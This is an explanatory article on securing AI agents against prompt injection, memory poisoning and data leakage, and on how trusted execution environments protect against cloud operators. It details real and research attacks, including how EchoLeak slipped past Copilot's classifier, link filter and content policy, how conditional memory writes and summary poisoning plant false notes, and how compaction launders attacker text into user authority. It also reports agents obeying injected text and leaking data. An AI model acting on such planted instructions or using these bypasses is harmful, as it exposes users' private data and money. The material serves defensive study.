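# Defences against prompt injection and data leakage in AI agents that use tools and keep state

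## Agents that use tools, and how text can take them over

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as searching a mailbox, making a bank transfer or changing a file. The program, called the harness, assembles the text that the model reads, runs the actions specified in the model's output, and stores any information needed for the next step. The functions that the harness can run for the model are the agent's tools.

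Agents are useful largely because they read text that people have no time to read. Their main weakness is that much of this text comes from strangers, who can word it so that the agent acts against its user, for example by leaking private data or spending the user's money. Engineers have built three kinds of software defence: filters that look for hostile text, permissions that limit what the agent may do, and information-flow control, which labels data and checks where it goes. Whoever operates the computer on which the agent runs may also try to read or alter its data. The defence against this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that prevents the operator from using software to read or alter the memory it protects. TEEs and email filters address different threats, so neither can replace the other.

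### The agent loop

Suppose Alice has an assistant that runs on a cloud company's computers. It reads her mail, pays her bills and keeps a memory of earlier work. She types a request to pay the plumber's bill.

1. The harness puts together the context, which is all the text the model will see on this call. It holds the standing instructions from the assistant's developer (the system prompt), a description of each tool, any notes from memory, and Alice's request.
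2. The model reads the context and produces text. In this case the text is a tool call: the name of the mail-search tool, with "plumber" as the thing to search for.
3. The harness recognises the call and runs the search. The model has no connection of its own to the mail server. All it ever does is produce text.
4. The harness adds the result, the full wording of the plumber's email, to the end of the context.
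5. The model reads the whole of this longer context and produces the next call, a bank transfer, with an amount and an account number that it has copied out of the email.
6. The harness makes the transfer and adds the bank's reply, and the loop goes round again until the model produces an ordinary answer for Alice.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle, with two optional stages before the tool call, a document store look-up and written reasoning. It also attributes agents' vulnerability to keeping everything in one context, with markers between the parts, whereas an ordinary program has separate inputs for different kinds of material. By step 5, the developer's rules, Alice's request and an email from someone she may never have met are all in the same text.

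### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the emails the search returns contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward Alice's tax folder to some address. If the model responds with the matching tool call, the harness will run it like any other. This is prompt injection, in which text in untrusted content makes the model do what the author of that text wants instead of what the user asked. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or the agent's operator may have written, which includes nearly everything Alice's tools return.

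In direct prompt injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's own message. The user may be the attacker, like a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, or may have pasted in the text without reading it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will come across it, in an email, a web page or a shared document. The distinction is useful for an assistant like Alice's, because Alice has no reason to attack herself but anyone with her email address can send her hostile text. Some researchers see no need for the distinction, including Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

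These attacks mainly harm integrity or confidentiality. Integrity fails when an attacker influences what the agent does or changes, for example by making it send a payment to the wrong account or delete a calendar entry. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) holds that a defence has to protect both the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. Attackers often violate integrity to breach confidentiality, since the usual way to steal a file from an agent is to make it do something it should not. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 described attacks on integrity and only four described attacks on confidentiality. The attacks in those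 four increasingly worked by hijacking the agent's actions.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. For example, a user enters a surname in a web form, and a badly written program pastes the entry into the middle of a query in SQL, the language used to command databases. If the entry contains SQL punctuation followed by another command, the database parses the whole string and runs that command along with the query.

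Programmers can stop this with a parameterised query. The program first sends the database the query with a blank where the surname will go, and the database parses it, which fixes the query's structure. The program then supplies the surname as a value for the blank. The database never parses the surname, so nothing in it can become a command. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern in other flaws that confuse data with commands. Measures such as making memory non-executable curbed buffer overflows, for instance, while attempts to recognise malicious input did much less.

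In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it can lead people to expect a similar fix for language models. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model uses all of its input to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. It never settles the structure of the request before the email comes in. Natural language has no grammar that marks one sentence as an order and the next as a report, and developers have trained the model to follow instructions.

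Developers tag user messages and tool results in the context and train models to give user messages more authority. But the tags are only tokens, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put real user messages inside the tag for tool results. If the tags determined how the model perceived text, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool text. Instead, in the four models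 they tried, it put the probability of user text at 76 to 88% and that of tool text at no more than 20%, so the models still registered text that sounded like a user's as user text.

How strongly a model registers text as coming from the user also affects its behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent send off a secret file, using the same hostile request in different wrappings. The success rate rose from 2% where the request registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the effect may not be as strong in the largest commercial models. Ye and colleagues also leave open whether better training could build a boundary that survives inside the model. David C is more pessimistic and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

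Even if a model never mistook data for an instruction, part of the problem would remain, because an agent has to let data influence what it does. Alice, for example, wants the bill to determine the size of the payment. Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent when the user has authorised the agent to decide its next step from what it finds, and they criticise existing tests for leaving such tasks out. A surname in a database query, by contrast, doesn't need to influence which operation the query performs.

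David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so it makes sense to assume that it will be confused at some point and to limit the consequences. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

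### EchoLeak: a leak without a click

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak a company's internal data. When an employee asks Copilot a question, the system fetches relevant material from the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and a model uses it to write an answer. Outsiders cannot ask Copilot questions, but they can add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

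*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, explains how the email reached the model. Retrieval systems typically cut documents into pieces and fetch the pieces closest in meaning to the question. So the team wrote one long email in many sections, each with the same instructions under a heading that employees are likely to ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence. An ordinary question could then bring a piece of the email into the context, beside the internal documents. The instructions told the reader to pick out the most sensitive information in view and build it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's answer included an image at that address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request sent the secret to the attacker, even though Copilot had no tool for sending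 email.

Microsoft had placed several safeguards along this route, and the email got past them all:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injection attempts. The email addressed its human recipient throughout and never mentioned an AI, so it read like office correspondence.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised links with the address written inline, and missed the variant of the same notation that puts the address further down, like a footnote. The same gap let images through.
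- The web page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's own services were, and one that belonged to Teams would fetch an outside address on request. The browser asked Teams, and Teams asked the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally mentions the documents behind an answer. The email told its reader, on grounds of compliance, never to refer to it.

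Ravia calls the core of the attack an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model access trusted data elsewhere in its context. Anything in that context could leak, including the chat history and every document Copilot had fetched.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and that the details became public on 11 June. They describe changes that strip the footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and reportedly an option to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Such changes block this route and narrow others, but they do not make the model better at distinguishing the content of an email from an instruction.

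Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) against a real company, and the flaw's public record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists no exploitation. In that record, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but only Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and a breach that spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

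*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, the product that EchoLeak targeted. In that attack, discovered in February 2024, a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a later attack, ShadowLeak, which used a crafted email against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while the agent was connected to a Gmail account. The outgoing request started from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might show no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

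### Four test cases for Alice's assistant

Alice's assistant is more powerful than Copilot was because it can send messages, move money and retain information. Four things might go wrong with it, and they need rather different defences.

1. The commanded leak. A stranger's email contains an instruction to send a private file from Alice's storage to an outside address.
2. The false account. An email that looks like the plumber's invoice gives a bank account that belongs to a thief. It contains no instruction of any kind, only a wrong number stated as a fact. Alice asks the assistant to pay the plumber.
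3. The planted note. An email leads the assistant to store a note in its long-term memory, say that invoices should always go in copy to a certain address. Nothing happens that day. Weeks later, in a session where nobody has opened the email, the assistant retrieves the note and acts on it.
4. The prying operator. An employee of the cloud company, or someone who has broken into its systems, reads the assistant's memory straight off the machine.

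The commanded leak is the textbook case of prompt injection, and EchoLeak is closely related. Whether the false account counts as prompt injection is debatable because the email gives no orders, but the money is lost either way, and a careful human bookkeeper might well have paid too. The planted note depends on state, meaning everything that survives from one model call to the next, so the harm comes later than the attack. In the case of the prying operator, the model makes no mistake.

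### The reference monitor

If the model can be confused, something outside it has to check its actions. The standard design for such a check dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that someone with a legitimate account might write programs to get at other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user's programs may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

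Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

- It must be tamperproof, since a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

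He gave a Honeywell machine of the day as an example of failure. Its hardware acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system switched this check off while doing work on a user's behalf, so the machine did not always invoke it. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

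In an agent, the natural place for a reference monitor is between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, after the model produces a tool call and before the harness runs it. The monitor is ordinary code with fixed rules. Text in an email may lead the model to produce any tool call, but it cannot change those rules. Narisetty and colleagues call every credible defence at the level of actions a reference monitor at the tool boundary, and they use Anderson's requirements as a checklist. A side channel breaks the requirement that the monitor is always invoked. EchoLeak's image request, for example, went out when the browser displayed an answer, so a check on tool calls alone would have missed it. The requirement that the monitor be verifiable is hard to meet when a language model writes the policy. On Alice's rented machine, the monitor must also be tamperproof against the cloud operator, which software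 alone cannot guarantee.

Anderson's list records what each user may do, but agents raise a problem that his setting did not have in this form. Alice's assistant acts for Alice, who may send her own tax return to anyone. A monitor that checks only whose agent is making the request will therefore let the assistant send the return even when injected text commanded it. To block the leak, the monitor needs rules narrower than Alice's own rights, or information about where the request came from.

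### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Anderson had little faith in testing security by attack. Hired intruders who get in reveal a flaw, but their failure doesn't show whether the system is secure. Designers of agents still need a way to compare defences, and the benchmark they cite most often is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is built around simulated applications with working tools and made-up data.

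Each of the benchmark's four environments has a set of user tasks, such as paying the bill in a given file, and a set of injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and plants the attacker's text in data that the agent will read while doing the user task.

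| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code decides the outcome of each run. For a user task, it checks the agent's answer and compares the state of the environment before and after the run. For an injection task, it checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a transfer of money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack the judge.

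Each agent is scored on three measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of the 629 pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate is meaningful only alongside the utility figures, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

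An agent can have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the original 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the theft. Those scores are now out of date (the best model at the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack), but a low rate from any small model may still reflect weakness rather than security.

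A bigger reservation is that many later papers have run only AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo as a framework to which others would keep adding attacks, including adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues object that running only the fixed set measures resistance to attacks that existed before the defence did. They cite twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success on such tests. Once attackers could adapt, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

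AgentDojo also covers only some of Alice's problems. It covers the commanded leak, but mostly not the false account, because it formulates each attacker's goal as an instruction to the agent. It does not cover the prying operator, which is a matter for hardware. The 2024 benchmark also did not test the planted note, because it did not give an agent several tasks over time without clearing its context. Debenedetti and colleagues recognised that this left out attacks in which an injection tells the agent to wait until the user asks for something that needs the right tools.

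## What an agent keeps between steps, and how an attack persists in it

Alice's assistant carries a good deal of information from one task to the next, unlike the agents in AgentDojo, which start each task afresh. The harness and the tools store this information and feed it back to the model, which retains nothing between calls. Microsoft (2026), in a June article on guarding AI memory, points out that memory lets an attacker spread an attack over time instead of having to "win" in a single prompt.

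### Five kinds of state

The current context grows throughout a session, so hostile text the assistant reads at step 4 is still there at step 40, after Alice has typed several more messages. This lets the attacker tie an instruction to something Alice will do later, such as answering a question, so that the resulting tool call looks like her own request.

When the context fills up during a long session, a compaction summary replaces the earlier part. A sentence planted in an email can survive in the summary after the email is gone, leaving less evidence of where it came from. Further rounds of compaction don't remove it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, planted a false instruction in conversations with pi, an open-source coding agent, and compacted each conversation five times. The summaries presented the instruction as the user's own in 67% of the conversations after the first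 round and in 67% after the fifth.

Long-term memory consists of notes that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in others. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email containing the false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may leak every invoice from then on, as happens to Alice in the case of the planted note.

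Files and records held by tools, such as Alice's address book, calendar and documents, survive even if she wipes the assistant's memory. If an email leads the assistant to change the plumber's account number in her contacts, every later session and any other program that uses the contacts will treat the new number as Alice's own record. Dabirsiaghi notes that cutting a coding agent off from the network doesn't remove this danger, because the agent can still write hostile code into a project for a trusted program to run later.

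Granted authority covers passwords and access tokens, standing approvals, and tasks the agent may finish. An attacker who arrives later can use permission that the user gave for something else, so no hostile text has to survive between steps. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, that let any other browser extension fake a user's click and so start built-in tasks such as reading Gmail. Manifold Security, the firm that found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical once the user had switched on the mode "Act without asking". Default settings can also grant too much authority. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, warns that a setup tool for Amazon's AgentCore platform automatically creates a role that exposes one agent's data to another.

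### Four ways into long-term memory

An outsider usually can't edit an agent's memory directly, so they have to get the agent to write to it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels for such writes, based on what starts the write and what determines its content.

1. Explicit instruction. Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as worded. Alice might type such a sentence herself, but a web page can contain the same sentence.
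2. Standing policy. The developer's system prompt tells the model to save whatever seems relevant or important. An attacker then needs no command, only a statement that looks worth keeping.
3. Compaction. When the context fills up or the session ends, a model condenses the conversation into memory. Attackers can repeat a claim in several wordings so that it seems important, and can make their text long enough to set off compaction while the claim is still in view.
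4. Experience turned into a skill. After a new kind of task, some agents write up the steps as a procedure to reuse. If one step came from an attacker, it becomes part of the procedure.

Skills are the most dangerous of these to corrupt, because the agent carries them out, whereas it only consults facts. Some agents also revise their skills after use and count each run that finishes without an error as a success, so later versions build on any step an attacker has added.

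### The MPBench experiments

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task, such as handling email or files, that includes text written by the attacker. A language model judge then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent gets a related question, and the judge checks whether the agent's answer or actions reflect the instruction.

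The benchmark's attack success rate counts notes that reached memory, whether or not they did any harm. Its retrieval success rate is the share of those notes that affected the later session. Across the two agents, the attack success rate averaged 50.46% and the retrieval success rate averaged 41.05%, but the agents' results differed greatly.

| What the attacker's text contains | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored notes that took effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored notes that took effect |
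|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A command that applies once the user says "yes" or similar | Explicit instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| One claim in several wordings | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| A false fact or policy, without a command | Standing policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
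| An invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A bad step in a task that becomes a skill | Skill | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

An attacker needs both stages to work. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. (OpenClaw has no skill channel, hence the gap in the table.) Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in rates to design. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory at just 2,200 characters, and copies what it has stored into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Features that help an agent with long projects also make it easier to poison.

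Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, but they differ in several other ways, so the experiment can't show how much each design choice matters. The email, Slack and web cases were also somewhat artificial, because the attacker's text arrived as a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. A real agent would have fetched the text with a tool.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) report higher figures in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They attacked five designs for personal assistants through email. About 98% of their poisoned messages ended up in memory, and about 60% later took effect. They attribute this to the assistants retaining nearly every interaction. In one example, a lasting version of the false account, an email says that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores this, and when the user next writes to the colleague, the message goes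 to the attacker.

Existing defences against prompt injection missed many of the attacks in MPBench. PromptArmor, which screens text with a 70-billion-parameter model, did best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard, a small classifier, caught 38.33%, while DataFilter and CommandSans each flagged about half of the harmless texts. PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks with conspicuous commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of the rest, which read like ordinary information. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks didn't help, and retraining PIGuard raised its overall detection rate only to 47.67%.

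### Laundering

A model usually rewords information before saving it to memory, and the new wording can change who the information seems to have come from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page with an instruction to resume a certain numbered workflow when setting up monitors. The agent stores this as "user workflow memory". The note keeps the instruction but not the fact that it came from a web page, so in a later session it looks like one of the user's habits.

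The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes losing a note's origin from laundering, in which the note seems to have more authority than its origin warrants. "Invoices should be copied to this address" has only lost its origin, while "Alice wants invoices copied to this address" is laundered because it attributes the instruction to Alice. Deleting suspicious phrases from the note wouldn't help, since by this stage it may contain none.

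In tests that Xu and colleagues derived from AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of stored memories presented text from outside sources as the user's history or something similar, even where few attacks led to a harmful action. The models that wrote the memories were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and their prompt didn't ask them to keep track of sources.

Dabirsiaghi found a cause of laundering that lies mostly in the harness rather than the model. Five of the nine coding-agent harnesses he examined flatten the conversation into one string, with plain-text labels to mark who said what, before passing it to the summarising model. An attacker can put a fake user label in a file or web page, and these harnesses don't neutralise it. The summarising model then can't distinguish the attacker's line from the user's, so even an accurate summary will attribute it to the user. The other four harnesses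 keep the speaker's role in a separate field that text in a file can't alter.

He planted the same forged approval in all nine harnesses, with 15 attempts on each across three leading models. The five flattening harnesses recorded it as the user's own in 87 to 100% of the summaries, and the other four never did. In a separate test on pi, removing the fake label but keeping the same words cut the rate from 87% to 6%.

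That 6% is hard to reconcile with the 96% or more that Xu and colleagues reported, because their attacks mostly needed no forged label. Neither study shows why the results differ. Leading models may attribute plain text to its source better than small ones do, or a prompt for summarising code may lead to fewer claims about the user's habits than a prompt for writing memories.

Once an attacker's instruction is in an agent's summary, it works almost as well as a real one from the user. Dabirsiaghi gave agents a task that required editing a certain file. In some runs, they also got a summary that put the file off limits. The agents planned to avoid the file in 98% of runs where the rule came from the user, 92% where an attacker had planted it, and 6% where there was no rule. An attacker could use such a rule to keep a code-review agent from checking a file that contains a back door.

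The same held for a forged approval to download and run a script. Agents ran the script in all five short conversations and in two of five very long ones, and the counts were the same when the approval was genuine. When Dabirsiaghi attacked the full pi program, the script ran in about half of the attempts. In the others, the agent had already inspected the script and raised doubts, and the summary included those doubts alongside the forged approval. A script designed to steal passwords never ran, even with the approval in the summary. Laundering gives an attacker the user's authority, but a model may still refuse a dangerous request from its user.

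### Notes that look harmless when stored

A check run when an agent stores a note covers only that note, before anything has gone wrong. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts poisoned notes by when the harm becomes visible.

- Harmful alone: a single false record, for example that a company's main service has moved to an address that belongs to the attacker.
- Harmful in combination: several notes that are each plausible. One says that there are two versions of the service, another that the new version is faster, and a third gives its address. Together they lead the agent to the attacker.
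- Dormant until triggered: a rule that has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as sending a hidden copy of the month-end accounts to an outsider. Alice's planted note belongs here.

Gao and colleagues wrote 1,227 cases and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without poison, the models did the tasks correctly 94% of the time. With poison and no defence, they gave the response the attacker wanted in 62.55% of cases.

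| Share of responses matching the attacker's aim | Harmful alone | In combination | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |

The consistency check stops most notes that are harmful on their own but lets through many more of those that are harmful only in combination. Giving less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval does little except against these combinations, which fail unless the agent retrieves all the pieces together.

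Gao and colleagues hold that notes that are harmful on their own can be detected when the agent stores them. That seems too hopeful for a note that gives the wrong account number for the plumber. This single note is harmful, but nothing in its wording shows that the number is wrong, and a consistency check can catch it only if the assistant already knows the right one.

How often a stored attack succeeds in later tasks also depends on the memory software. Yang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The agent worked through sequences of 3 to 35 AgentDojo tasks, and the attacker's text appeared in a single tool result during the first task. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15 to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After a second model had tuned the text to each system, the range was 30 to 71%.

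A test that stops at the end of the first session can miss nearly all of these delayed effects. With the memory system Graphiti, the tuned text worked in 4% of the sessions in which the agent read it, but took effect later in 30% of runs.

Deleting the original poisoned note may not be enough either, because when an agent acts on the note and then stores a record of what it did, the record can contain the poison too. Of the later sessions in which agents retrieved tuned poison, 37 to 63% involved an entry the system had created or rewritten after the attack.

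These runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues first stored around 50 ordinary conversations in the memory and mixed tasks from all four AgentDojo environments, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It affected none with the memory system Letta, but with another system, Memora, it still took effect at least once in 45% of runs. A memory that already holds conversations therefore makes the harm rarer but doesn't reliably prevent it.

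### Memory attacks on real products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to plant false memories in Google's Gemini in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025). Gemini generally avoided calling sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted material. Rehberger's document got round this by making Gemini end its summary with a question and an instruction to save certain false facts about the user if the user answered with a word such as "yes" or "no". When the user answered, Gemini saved the false facts. Google judged the likelihood and impact low. The attack did need the user to continue the chat, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something. The conditional command in MPBench, which took full effect on Hermes in about 70% of cases, is the same kind of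 attack.

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes an attack through the summary that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can write at the end of a session. Unit 42 built a travel chatbot with Amazon's default prompts and had a user ask it to read a web page. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers around the conversation in the summariser's prompt, which made part of the page look like instructions to the summariser. The chatbot answered the user normally because the hidden text targeted only the summary. Bedrock then added the poisoned summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions, and the chatbot sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional guardrails off, and Amazon replied that turning them on gives effective protection.

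Both of those were researchers' demonstrations. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) found companies trying something similar on the public, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies, all of them real firms and some in health and finance. Some of the tools for making these buttons were free to download. The figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded, only that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

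### Leakage by accumulation

State can also leak secrets when no one has planted anything in it. Suppose Alice's assistant helps with her tax return on Monday and summarises a stranger's web page on Thursday. An attacker who put instructions in that page could steal whatever the assistant has or can fetch on Thursday, which includes her tax figures if they are still in its context, a summary or its memory. Neither task need look risky by itself. The more the assistant keeps, the more a single injection can reach, and Bedrock lets developers keep session summaries for up to 365 days.

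Researchers have shown such leaks in several products. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that an injected prompt could make Gemini visit a web address containing the user's saved information and location, which sent the data to whoever ran the site. Google had already restricted leaks through images and ordinary links. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) found that asking xAI's Grok to summarise a hostile page could leak the user's chat history. Adversa AI told xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August.

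The Bedrock attack combined accumulation with a planted note. Because the note stayed in memory, it could expose conversations that took place after the user opened the page.

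## Trusted execution: what hardware isolation protects, and from whom

Everything that Alice's assistant retains, including the tax figures in its context and the token that opens her bank account, is in the memory of a computer that belongs to someone else. The prying operator can read it without injecting anything. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of all of them. Encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but the processor has to decrypt the data before working on it, and the hypervisor can then read it.

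TEEs address this gap, and the industry calls their use confidential computing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and another 57% said theirs were testing it.

### How the hardware keeps the operator out

In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the protected virtual machine's memory, so anyone who reads it from outside gets only scrambled data. The processor also enforces a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a research group's account of an attack on SEV-SNP, the encryption provides confidentiality and the table protects integrity.

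Isolation alone would be little use to Alice, because she can't see the machine. The cloud company could run her assistant on an ordinary server and tell her that it was a protected one, or it could protect an altered copy of the program. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of the code it is running, lets her check. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, describe the sequence for agents on Arm processors. For Alice, whose phone would do the checking, it would go roughly like this:

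1. The hypervisor loads the assistant's program into a new protected virtual machine. This copy contains no secrets, so anyone may see it.
2. The hardware measures the program by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The program opens an encrypted connection to Alice's phone and sends a report with the measurement and the version of the chip's firmware. A trusted part of the processor has signed this report with a key that only genuine hardware should have.
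4. The phone checks the signature, makes sure that the report is fresh and not a recording of an old one, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. Only then does the phone send the secrets, such as the password for Alice's mail and the key to the assistant's stored memory.

If the cloud company changes the program at the first step, the measurement won't match and the secrets never leave the phone. But the phone needs an expected measurement to compare against, so somebody Alice trusts must have examined the version of the code that produces it. If that version already contains a back door, it will pass the check every time.

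### Enclaves, virtual machines and graphics processors

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, a selected part of one program. Its small size limits how much code can access the secrets, so it suits jobs such as handling passwords. It suits a whole agent poorly because protected memory is limited and each move into or out of the enclave takes time. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel announced in October 2026 that it would end SGX after its next generation of server chips but support existing machines into the early 2030s.

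Intel is concentrating instead on TDX, which, like SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Developers can move an existing agent into a confidential virtual machine with little rewriting, but much more code sits inside the boundary, with less separation between its parts. A flaw in the component that opens email attachments could expose the bank token held in the same machine.

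Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Bodea, Misono and colleagues point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) that a confidential virtual machine leaves GPU memory exposed to the hypervisor. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode to deal with this. The system encrypts data before it crosses from the processor to the GPU, which keeps it in a protected region of its memory. Forough and colleagues cite a benchmark in which this protection reduced the GPU's throughput by only 4 to 8%. To be fully covered, Alice's assistant would need a confidential virtual machine for the harness and a confidential GPU for the model, and her phone would need evidence about both. The protection would still not extend to her mail provider or her bank.

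A sandbox confines a program so that it can't damage the computer it runs on, whereas a TEE keeps the computer's operator from interfering with the program. Agents often need sandboxes because they run code that a model has written. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. A TEE wouldn't have blocked those commands. Developers who also want to stop the operator from reading Alice's mail, which a sandbox can't do, can put the sandbox inside a TEE.

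### Four adversaries

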